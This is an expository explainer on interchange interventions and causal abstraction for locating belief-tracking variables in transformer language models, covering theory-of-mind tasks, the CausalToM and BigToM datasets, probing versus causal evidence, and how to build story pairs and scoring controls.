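# Interchange interventions for locating belief and attribution variables in transformers

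## What a belief variable is and what swapping activations can show

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on two related texts, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes in the way a hypothesis predicts. Researchers use this method to work out what different parts of a language model represent. They have used it to look for the model's record of who believes what, which is the part of its state that makes it give one answer about what a character thinks and another about what is true.

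The classic example of such a difference is the Sally–Anne task from developmental psychology, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move, but most children under four say the box. Psychologists call this a false-belief task and use it to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 language models, notes that critics have disputed the task's validity, but it remains in wide use.

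Capable language models now routinely pass tests of this kind, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The model might name the place that the story mentions first. If it does keep track of Sally's belief, something in the network links the basket to her rather than to Anne or the narrator, who both know the object has moved. The question is where in the network that link is and what form it takes.

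### Four things an experiment might find

To track who believes what, a network needs several pieces of information, which it could keep in different places. Suppose that in a text, Anna believes a cup is blue, Ben believes it is green, and it is actually red. The network needs to represent the believed content, here a colour, and the identity of the holder, Anna or Ben. It also needs a link between each holder and the right content, because otherwise it could mix them up. Finally, it needs to represent the frame, meaning the perspective a question is about. The correct answer to "What colour does Anna think the cup is?" is blue, but the correct answer to "What colour is the cup?" is red.

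The holder and the frame are easy to confuse. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found evidence that models look up a belief by a kind of address, which depends partly on which character the question names. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, point out that such an address does not mark the frame. It distinguishes one character from another, but not a character's belief from the truth.

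Attribution also includes reported speech. Like a belief attribution, "Ben said that the cup is green" has a content, a holder (the speaker), a link between them and a frame. Steele and colleagues tested reported speech as one of nine kinds of context, alongside beliefs, paintings, dreams and the past. Models respond differently to a report than to a plain statement, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the probability estimates of seven model configurations shifted only about 5% to 25% less after "someone said that p" than after p, and they shifted in the opposite direction more often after the report.

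### How a transformer carries information forward

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, has 36. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running vector at a token the residual stream, and they call the numbers that a network computes while processing a text its activations. For the token at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, the residual stream changes like this:

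$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, a much later layer can still use what an early layer added.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side. A head computes a query vector $q_t$ from the token that is looking for information, and a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$ from each token $s$ that it might look at. It then compares the query with each key:

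$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. The queries and keys determine the attention weight $\alpha_{t \to s}$. The larger this weight is, the more of the value $v_s$ the head copies from token $s$ to token $t$.

In these models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes Sally's name, it has no access to the question that comes later, so the vectors over the story are the same whatever the question is. The model produces its answer at the last token, and by then attention must have brought forward whatever the answer needs from the story. Finding where the network records a belief therefore means finding both the token and the layer.

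### One interchange intervention, step by step

Prakash and colleagues wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container, and told the models to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about the container being asked about. One of the models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gets about 95% of the basic questions right.

1. Choose an original text. David fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. There is no Bob in the story, so the model answers "unknown".
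2. Choose a counterfactual text. It is the same except that Bob takes David's place in the story, and the model answers "beer".
3. Run the model on the counterfactual text and save the residual-stream vectors at Bob's name in the story, at some chosen layer.
4. Run the model on the original text. At the same layer, overwrite the vectors at David's name with the saved ones, and leave every other vector alone.
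5. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the answer.

If the copied vectors carry the holder's identity, the answer should change from "unknown" to "beer", and it does when the swap is made at suitable layers. Bob's name comes before the word "beer" in the story, so the copied vectors cannot encode the drink. They supply a match for the character in the question, and the model gets "beer" from the original text.

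A swap at the first layer shows little, because the vector there holds hardly more than the name and replacing it amounts to editing the text. Experimenters therefore repeat the swap layer by layer and token by token to see where the effect begins and stops. They score each setting by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of text pairs on which the altered model gives the predicted answer. They can also swap only a subspace of the vector, meaning some of its directions, and leave the rest unchanged.

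The prediction depends on which information the swap is meant to transfer. For the earlier text about Anna, Ben and the red cup, the answer to a question about what Anna thinks is blue without any intervention.

| Target of the swap | How the counterfactual text differs | Predicted answer about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Anna believes the cup is brown | Brown |
| Holder | The question asks about Ben | Green |
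| Link | Anna believes green and Ben believes blue | Green |
| Frame | The question asks about the real colour | Red |

Two of these swaps turn blue into green, so asking only about Anna cannot distinguish them. Asking about Ben would help, because exchanging the links should change the answer about him from green to blue, while copying in his identity should leave it unchanged. Copying just the word "green" would also produce the same answer as the link swap described in the table. Much of the work in these experiments is choosing pairs of texts that rule out such alternatives.

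Steering adds a fixed direction to a network's activations, whereas an interchange copies in a state from a matched run. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) applies steering to reported speech. Its prompts attributed the same wrong answer either to a verified expert source or to the user, and three models favoured the wrong answer more strongly when it came from the source. Kumar and Chopra then computed a direction from the average difference between source prompts and user prompts, and used it to push the activations of source prompts towards those of user prompts. This removed 55% to 61% of the gap without changing the text, which is good evidence that some internal signal about the speaker affects the answer. But an average difference reflects anything that distinguishes the two wordings, and they do not claim that their direction carries only the speaker's identity.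 A matched pair reduces this problem because its two texts can differ in a single name.

### Why decoding a belief is not enough

An older and simpler method is to train a probe, a classifier (usually linear) that predicts some property of the text from the network's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct with stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed each story, and a probe on each attention head had to predict whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view. Probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

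Yet the same model answered only 33% of two-option false-belief questions correctly. Its activations contained information about what the character believed, but its answers did not reflect it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the probes left the role of these representations unclear, and then intervened on the activations. When they pushed the activations along the direction of the probe for the character's belief, accuracy was 30%. Pushing along the direction of a probe trained jointly on the character's view and the true facts raised it to 66%. Both probes could decode beliefs, but only the intervention showed which direction affected the answers.

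A probe can succeed on information that the network does not use, because the probe is trained separately and will use anything in the activations that correlates with the label. The vector at the end of a story contains traces of many things, and a probe can even score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers introduced control tasks, which give words random labels, to catch this memorising, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. If the probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its high score on the real labels means little. But passing this check does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Elazar and colleagues tested for use by removing a probe's directions from the activations and measuring how much the network's performance changed.

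Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran this kind of test on a task where the correct procedure is clear. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe could recover the depth of nesting fairly well (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), but removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its opener, cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. The network may still make some use of the depth information, since further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that it helps to direct attention. These networks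 are also tiny, and the gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses could be smaller on tasks that require combining several variables.

Larger models show similar mismatches. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that detects true and false statements in a language model. It reports that choosing features partly by how active they were flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as choosing the features most closely aligned with the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects, where activations in the middle layers affected the count even though a probe could barely read it from them.

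Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe on the colour words could tell with perfect accuracy whether a colour belonged to the belief or to reality. Using questions about belief, the researchers found the part of the activations at those words that controls the answer. Swapping that part affected answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief, so it did not carry the distinction that the probe detected.

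A swap tests whether the network itself uses the information, whereas a probe tests a classifier that the researcher has attached to the network. The layers after the swap run as usual, and if they don't use the copied information, the answer stays the same. A swap is also more informative than removing information, which usually just makes the network worse and can do so for many reasons. Because a swap inserts activations that the network computed on another text, the researcher can use the hypothesis to predict the exact answer that should follow. A swap that doesn't change the answer is weaker evidence, because the network may hold a second copy of the information at a token that the researcher didn't alter.

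### What "belief" means here

In this research, a belief variable is a part of the network's state that controls its answers about a character. This is much weaker than belief in the ordinary sense. Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria for counting a language model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the structures they found meet these criteria. Prakash and colleagues caution that their findings describe computational mechanisms and are not evidence of conscious reasoning or sentience.

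Zhu and colleagues trained some of their probes on what is actually true in the story and describe the result as the model's own belief. That term can mislead, because the label is only a fact within a piece of fiction. A network can represent the fact that Noor's pitcher now holds almond milk, much as a reader keeps track of a novel's plot, without holding any view about a real pitcher. A swap that changes "basket" to "box" would show that the copied activations control the network's answer about Sally, but not whether the network itself believes anything about the marble.

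## Writing the hypothesis as a causal model

The predicted answers about Anna's red cup came from common sense about what each swap should do. Predicting this way is harder when a hypothesis has several steps, and researchers may be tempted to adjust the prediction after seeing the result. They therefore write the hypothesis as a causal model, a small algorithm with named variables. Swapping a variable in the algorithm gives a prediction, which they test by swapping activations in the network. Causal abstraction is the theory of when the results of the two swaps should match.

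### An example from arithmetic

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first and then adds $z$. The causal model for this hypothesis has three inputs, an intermediate variable $S = x + y$, and an output $S + z$. The next step is to pick a place in the network that might hold $S$, and the last is to test that place with swaps.

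Suppose the original input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the counterfactual input is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. In the causal model, setting $S$ to its counterfactual value changes the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If a location in the network holds $S$, copying that location's activations from the counterfactual run into the original run should also produce 12. Copying from a location that holds the finished sum would produce 15, and copying from one the network doesn't use would leave the output at 6.

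With these numbers, a location that held only $x$ would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and one that held only $y$ or only $z$ would also give 9. An answer of 9 would therefore refute the hypothesis without showing what should replace it. The counterfactual input (4, 7, 9) is better because each case gives a different answer, with 14 for a location that holds $x + y$, 9 for $x$, 11 for $y$ and 12 for $z$.

If the network matches the causal model on every pair of inputs, the experimenter also learns that the later layers do not get $z$ from the location, even though its activations may correlate with $z$.

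### Alignment and the matching condition

An alignment specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable of the causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it in two parts. The first part assigns each variable $A$ its own set of network components $F_A$, such as a group of neurons or the whole vector at one token and layer. These sets cannot overlap, and some components may belong to none of them. The second part maps the activations of $F_A$ to the values of $A$. Many slightly different vectors can map to the same value, such as "second character".

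Experimenters can build this map by running the network and the causal model on each input and pairing the activations at $F_A$ with the value of $A$. This defines the map only for activations that some input produces, so states copied from real runs have a meaning under the theory, but invented vectors do not. If two inputs produce identical activations at $F_A$ but different values of $A$, no consistent map exists, and the alignment is wrong.

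The central condition is that matched swaps give matched outputs. Let $N$ be the network, $H$ the causal model, $o$ the original input and $c$ the counterfactual input. Write $F_A(c)$ for the activations of $F_A$ when the network runs on $c$, and $A(c)$ for the value of $A$ when the causal model runs on $c$. Then the condition is:

$$\mathrm{out}\big(N_{F_A \leftarrow F_A(c)}(o)\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(H_{A \leftarrow A(c)}(o)\big)$$

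The left side is the network's answer to the original input after the swap, and the right side is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap. Strictly, the causal model abstracts the network only if the two sides agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, including when several variables are swapped at once. The full definition also requires all the causal model's variables to match their counterparts in the network, but experiments usually check only the output.

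Researchers can check every case in a tiny network. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and returns true if both pairs match or both differ. Three possible shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of inputs for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping two variables from separate inputs. The network matched the algorithm in every case, as expected, because they had chosen its weights to implement it.

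Nobody can try every input to a language model, and trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore use a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). For a set $P$ of text pairs:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(o,c) \in P} \mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{out}\big(N_{F_A \leftarrow F_A(c)}(o)\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(H_{A \leftarrow A(c)}(o)\big)\Big]$$

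The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The score depends on the variable, the location and the choice of pairs, so a figure such as 0.90 means little unless all three are reported. If $o$ and $c$ are the same text, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

### The belief-tracking algorithm

Prakash and colleagues wrote a causal model for their stories about two characters who cannot see each other's actions. Take this original text: Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The algorithm works as follows:

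1. Assign ordering IDs. An ordering ID is an internal code for whether something was the first or second of its kind in the text. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. Bind each drink to its character and object. The algorithm stores copies of the character's and object's IDs with the drink's ID. Beer gets the address (character 1, object 1), and coffee gets (character 2, object 2).
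3. Turn the question into a pointer. The question names Carla and the cup, so the pointer is (character 2, object 2).
4. Fetch the drink's ordering ID. The pointer matches the address stored with coffee, which yields "drink 2".
5. Fetch the word. The algorithm uses "drink 2" as a new pointer, finds the drink with that ID, and outputs "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback. A pointer at a later token matches an address at an earlier token and retrieves the information stored there, called the payload. Step 4 completes the binding lookback, and step 5 is the answer lookback. After step 4, the algorithm has the number of the right drink but not yet the word. The hypothesis's most distinctive prediction comes from this intermediate stage.

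The causal model is also limited. It has no separate variable for what the cup really contains, and the same steps would answer a question about what Carla poured. It does not cover every question in the dataset. If the question asks what Carla believes the bottle contains, the pointer is (character 2, object 1), which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown", but the published pseudocode has no step that produces it.

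### One pair worked through

In the counterfactual text, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Bob then fills his bottle with another new drink, say water. The question is still what Carla believes the cup contains, and the correct answer is now tea. The algorithm's variables take these values in the two runs:

| Variable | Original run | Counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer from the question | Character 2, object 2 | Character 1, object 1 |
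| Ordering ID of the drink | Drink 2 | Drink 1 |
| Answer word | Coffee | Tea |

The experimenter makes the swap at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". This token is the same in both texts, so the swap does not amount to replacing one input word with another. The causal model predicts a different result depending on what the copied activations hold:

| Information copied | What happens next in the original run | Predicted answer |
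|---|---|---|
| Answer word | The network outputs the copied word | Tea |
| Ordering ID of the drink | The network fetches the first drink in the original story | Beer |
| Pointer from the question | The pointer matches Bob and the bottle, which leads to the first drink | Beer |
| Nothing relevant | Retrieval continues as before | Coffee |

Beer is the most informative outcome because neither run produces it without a swap. The counterfactual text does not mention beer, so the copied vector cannot have supplied the word. To produce beer, the network has to use a reference copied from the counterfactual run to look something up in the original run. Tea is weaker evidence, since almost any hypothesis implies that the last token eventually holds the finished answer. An irrelevant swap would leave the original answer, coffee, unchanged. Prakash and colleagues found both beer and tea, at different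 layers.

Even so, the model should answer "beer" whether the swap copied the drink's ordering ID or the pointer from the question, because in these stories the first character always has the first object and the first drink. Telling the two apart requires further swaps at other tokens. Beer is also the only other drink in the original story, so a swap that merely disrupted retrieval would sometimes produce it by accident.

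### Rival causal models

A good score for one causal model does not rule out others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that a single algorithm can align with different parts of it. The best way to choose between hypotheses is therefore to find swaps for which they predict different answers. There are at least three plausible alternatives to ordering IDs:

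- **A stored belief table.** While processing the story, the network builds a record such as "Carla: cup, coffee". The question then looks up the entry by name.
- **Re-reading on demand.** The network keeps no such record. When the question arrives, it searches the story for Carla and the cup by name and copies the drink.
- **Most recent mention.** The network ignores the characters and names the last drink in the text.

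For the pair of stories above, the predictions are:

| Causal model | Counterfactual run, no swap | Swap at the last token, before the word is fetched | Swap at the last token, after the word is fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs | Tea | Beer | Tea |
| Stored belief table | Tea | Coffee | Tea |
| Re-reading on demand | Tea | Coffee | Tea |
| Most recent mention | Water | Coffee | Water |

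All four models give coffee for the original text, so a correct answer there favours none of them. The most-recent-mention model answers water for the counterfactual text, so it fails even without a swap. Looking for such failures first is worthwhile because it requires only an ordinary run of the model.

The belief table and re-reading both predict coffee for the early swap because the question is the same in both texts. The copied activations would refer to "Carla" and "cup", and in the original story those names still lead to coffee. An answer of beer would therefore count only against the versions of these hypotheses that look things up by name. A belief table with rows numbered by order of appearance would also predict beer, so this swap tests how the network looks up a belief rather than whether it recorded the belief in advance.

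To test when the network records the belief, an experimenter could swap the activations at the last token of the story, before the question begins. If the belief table is there, the swap changes Carla's entry to tea, and the answer should be tea. If the network instead uses the earlier words to answer, the answer should stay coffee. But an answer of coffee would rule out only a table at that token, since the network could spread its record over many tokens.

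Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied a similar question with boxes instead of beliefs. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a query about one box. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token of the prompt. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 0.3 accuracy on objects mentioned in the text (chance was about 0.12). Probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once the question is clear and does not keep a running record of all the boxes. This favours retrieval on demand, though linear probes could miss a record in a more complicated format, and the model may treat beliefs differently from boxes.

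Rival hypotheses can also each be partly right. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of pointer that a model might use to retrieve linked items. Their original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. After a swap at the last token, the predictions are:

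- jam, if the copied state points to the second position in the list;
- ale, if it carries Ann's name;
- pie, if it points directly to the word "pie";
- tea, if the swap has no effect.

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it was also the counterfactual answer, so the copied activations might contain the word itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the counterfactual answer was "cod", which the original text never mentions. If the activations held the word itself, the model would output "cod", but a pointer would refer to nothing in the original text. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, a swap just before retrieval did not produce "cod", but a swap one layer later did. The later swap shows that the model can output a word absent from the text, so the earlier activations must have held a pointer.

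They found that language models mix all three pointers. In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. They then built a causal model that combined the three pointers and scored how closely its predicted probabilities matched those of gemma-2-2b-it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model averaged 0.95. A model that used position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item equal probability.

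This matters for the belief-tracking algorithm because ordering IDs encode position. Prakash and colleagues tested them mainly in stories with two characters, and repeated the no-visibility experiments with three characters in one model. Good results in these stories do not show that models rely on order alone in stories with many characters.

### What 72 matches in 80 pairs means

Prakash and colleagues used 80 pairs of texts in each experiment. If a swap predicted to give the other drink in the story did so in 72 of them, the IIA would be 72/80 = 0.90, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.95. Even 80 matches out of 80 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 0.95. The interval accounts only for chance in which pairs were drawn. The stories come from a few templates filled with different names, objects and drinks, so the interval does not show how the result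 would carry over to other kinds of story.

Interpreting the score also requires the right chance level. A damaged network that no longer represents which drink is which might still name one of the two in the story, and would then match the prediction half the time, whereas a random word from its vocabulary would almost never match. Chance would then give 40 matches on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 72 is far too many to be luck. If the network were equally likely to answer coffee, beer or tea, the chance level would be one third, and adding more drinks to the story would lower it further.

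Pairs for which the causal model predicts no change can inflate the score. Prakash and colleagues use only texts that the transformer already answers correctly, so if half the pairs were like this, a swap with no effect would score 0.50. Geiger and colleagues (2021) call a pair "impactful" if the swap changes the causal model's output, and they focus on such pairs to isolate the effect of the intervention.

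Sometimes a hypothesis should be compared with a simpler one rather than with guessing. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to work out whether "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" is true. The hypothesis that one location held the final answer scored about 0.78, but the location behaved as if it tracked only $r$, which equals the final answer whenever $p$ and $q$ are not both true.

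The score was so high because copying $r$ alone usually gives the predicted answer. Suppose that $p$, $q$ and $r$ are each true half the time and the pairs are random. If $r$ is true in the counterfactual text, which happens in half of the pairs, copying $r$ always gives the predicted answer. If $r$ is false, copying it gives the predicted answer whenever "$p$ and $q$" has the same truth value in both texts, which happens five times in eight. The expected score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, so a location that never held the final answer could easily score 0.78.

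## Building pairs of stories that isolate one variable

The logic example showed that a wrong hypothesis can score highly if the pairs are poorly chosen. Stories about beliefs are harder to control than formulas, because changing one word can also change the plot or the length of the text. Researchers therefore generate the stories from templates with slots for the names, objects and contents.

### From a variable to a pair

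Take the story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, neither seeing what the other does. To find where the model represents which character a question is about, an experimenter could build pairs like this:

1. Choose one variable of the causal model, here the character in the question.
2. Change only what moves that variable. The original text asks what Bob believes the cup contains and the counterfactual text asks the same about Carla. Even small extra edits can matter. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports that people, and language models on average, were more likely to name an object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". A pair that changed the verb as well as the name would mix two effects.
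3. Keep token positions matched. If a name takes up one token in one text and two in the other, every later word shifts, and a vector copied by position lands on the wrong word. The simplest remedy is to use words with the same number of tokens.
4. Fix the predicted output before making the swap. Copying Carla's identity into the question about Bob should change "unknown" to "coffee". The reverse swap would be weaker evidence, because a model whose retrieval had simply failed might also answer "unknown".
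5. Run the model on both texts without a swap, and keep the pair only if both answers are correct.
6. Set aside some names and templates for testing. This matters most when the experimenter fits something to the pairs, such as a subspace, which might work only for the words used in fitting.

Researchers usually complete only half of the last step. Prakash and colleagues fitted their subspaces on 80 pairs and checked them on another 80, and Steele and colleagues tested on word combinations they had not used for fitting. But the new items mostly followed the same templates as the ones used for fitting.

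### CausalToM and BigToM

The stories about Bob and Carla come from CausalToM, a dataset that Prakash and colleagues built for swapping experiments. Each story has two characters, two objects and two states, which are the drinks in these examples. The prompt opens with six rules. One is the rule about answering "unknown", and another is that characters form beliefs only by acting or by watching someone else act.

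There are four templates. One leaves out who can see whom, and the other three add visibility sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." With those sentences, Bob knows what is in the cup but Carla does not know what is in the bottle. Each template allows four questions, since the experimenter can ask about either character and either object.

The slots draw on lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. If these combine freely, each template has about 2.2 billion possible fillings, and the 80 pairs in each experiment are a random sample.

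CausalToM also differs from the Sally–Anne task in that nobody changes a container's contents after it is filled, so no character ever holds a false belief. A character either knows what is in the container or has no belief about it.

An existing dataset, BigToM, does include false beliefs. Its stories, such as the one about Noor's oat milk, are AI-generated from causal templates. BigToM was the only dataset Prakash and colleagues found that met their two conditions: models could solve it reliably, and it paired each story with several counterfactual versions. Scores in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) illustrate the first condition. Llama 3.3 scored 96.4% on a corrected version of BigToM but only 57.3% on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally–Anne-style stories.

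BigToM still did not let Prakash and colleagues make all the changes they needed. In one story, someone opens a gate and the released water causes a flood. If the gate stays closed in the counterfactual version, the later flood makes no sense. They also needed to vary details that BigToM's stories hold fixed, such as which character goes with which object. In CausalToM, they can change any of these details without disturbing the rest of the story. They kept BigToM for a limited check of whether their findings generalized.

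### Which models could do the task

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on CausalToM, with ten runs of 100 stories in each condition. They studied the models that scored above 80% both with and without visibility sentences. Only the first three models in this table passed. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a network learns in training.

| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
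|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did as well as the largest models except when it had to infer who had seen what, so it would have passed a threshold based on the first condition alone.

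These scores do not measure a general ability to reason about beliefs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored only 73.4% in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, where people scored 82.7% and guessing would give 50%. The passages in that paper follow the Sally–Anne pattern, except that the first character is sometimes present for the move. The model gets no rules about how beliefs form and has to complete a sentence instead of answering a question. It is hard to tell which of these differences accounts for the lower score.

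The passages are also balanced. Each of the 12 scenarios has 16 versions, covering every combination of four two-way choices: whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence says "thinks" or "looks for", which location comes first, and which the text mentioned most recently. A model that always named the first location, or always the most recently mentioned one, would therefore score only 50%.

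### Shortcuts and altered tests

This kind of balancing became important because early results on false-belief tasks proved fragile. As *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)* recounts, Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 newly written tasks and found that it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In one standard task, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so someone who reads the label without looking inside falsely believes the bag contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could pass such tasks but fail when a small change, such as making the bag transparent, removed the false belief.

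In another of Ullman's versions, a trusted friend has already told the character what is in the bag. *The Theory of Mind Utility (2026)* describes models that fail this version as fixating on the most recent or most noticeable cue. Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran further stress tests in 2024 and also concluded that models relied on shortcuts.

Later models do much better. De Haan and colleagues wrote new items based on Ullman's changes, in case his originals were in the training data. They asked several models 14 questions, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. On ten of the questions, Claude got full marks when it could reason before answering and averaged 70% when it could not. On the other four, GPT-5 got half marks on two, and every other score was zero.

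In those four questions, a man returns to a room where someone has moved his flower, either from one see-through container to another or from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. He should see it straight away, but the models usually answered that he would look in the old place. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the task requires picturing the scene.

The wording may also have contributed to the failures. All the reasoning models correctly answered a question about a see-through shoe box, but that text states that you can see what is inside. The flower stories leave the reader to infer this. They also say that the man doesn't know what happened while he was away, which suggests the old place as the answer. Without human scores on these items, it is hard to know how much the failures mean.

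The strongest models have little room left to improve on standard tests. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, up to GPT-5.1, and found that average accuracy on established question types clustered between 90% and 100%. Accuracy was about 15% lower on second-order false beliefs, which are beliefs about someone else's false belief, than on first-order ones. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can act to produce beliefs in others. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people.

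Some of this success could come from recognising the test. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, GPT-5 had to predict how people would answer a question about a violin that someone had moved. Between 46% and 62% of its reasoning traces mentioned research findings. This suggests that the model recognised the type of task, although the mentions are less surprising because the prompt referred to human participants.

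### Controls for recency and copying

Steele and colleagues designed their items to rule out two shortcuts: repeating the latest colour in the text, and copying the only colour there. They distinguish asserted beliefs, which the text states, from derived beliefs, which the model must infer from what a character saw. Their main items look like this:

| Type of item | Text | Sentence to complete | Correct answer |
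|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted belief | Anna believes the cup is blue. | Anna thinks the cup is… | Blue |
| Derived belief | Anna paints the cup blue, then Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. | Carol thinks the cup is… | Blue |
| Belief against reality | Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is really red. | Anna thinks the cup is… / In fact the cup is… | Blue / Red |
| Second-order belief | Ben thinks the cup is blue, but Anna knows that it is red. | Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is… | Blue |

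All types but the first contain two competing colours, and the order of the clauses is random, which makes it possible to measure the order gap. For derived beliefs, this gap is the difference in accuracy between items where the painter Carol saw acts last and items where that painter acts first. A model that tracks what Carol saw should do equally well on both.

A simple calculation shows why the gap matters. Suppose a model names the latest colour on a share $r$ of the items and correctly tracks the belief on the rest. It is then always right when the seen painter acts last, and right on a share $1-r$ when the seen painter acts first. If the two orders are equally common:

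$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{r}{2}, \qquad \text{order gap} = r$$

Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.87 on these items, but its order gap was 0.28. With $r = 0.28$ the formula gives an accuracy of 0.86, so the model may have been naming the latest colour on more than a quarter of the items. Three 7B models from different families solved the task in either order.

To check for copying, Steele and colleagues compared second-order items that mention one colour with items that mention two. A 3B model scored 0.94 on the one-colour items, which can be answered by copying the colour from the text. It scored 0.28 on the two-colour items, well below the 0.50 expected from choosing at random, because it tended to give the cup's real colour.

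The asserted-belief items in the table have only one colour, so answering them correctly is not evidence that a model can attribute beliefs. But they end with the same kind of sentence as the derived-belief items, so researchers can use them to test whether a swap developed on one type also works on the other.

### Base models, instruction tuning and prompts

A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. On CausalToM with visibility sentences, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.43 as a base model and 0.91 after instruction tuning. A low score from a base model can therefore mean either that it lacks the ability or that the prompt did not bring it out.

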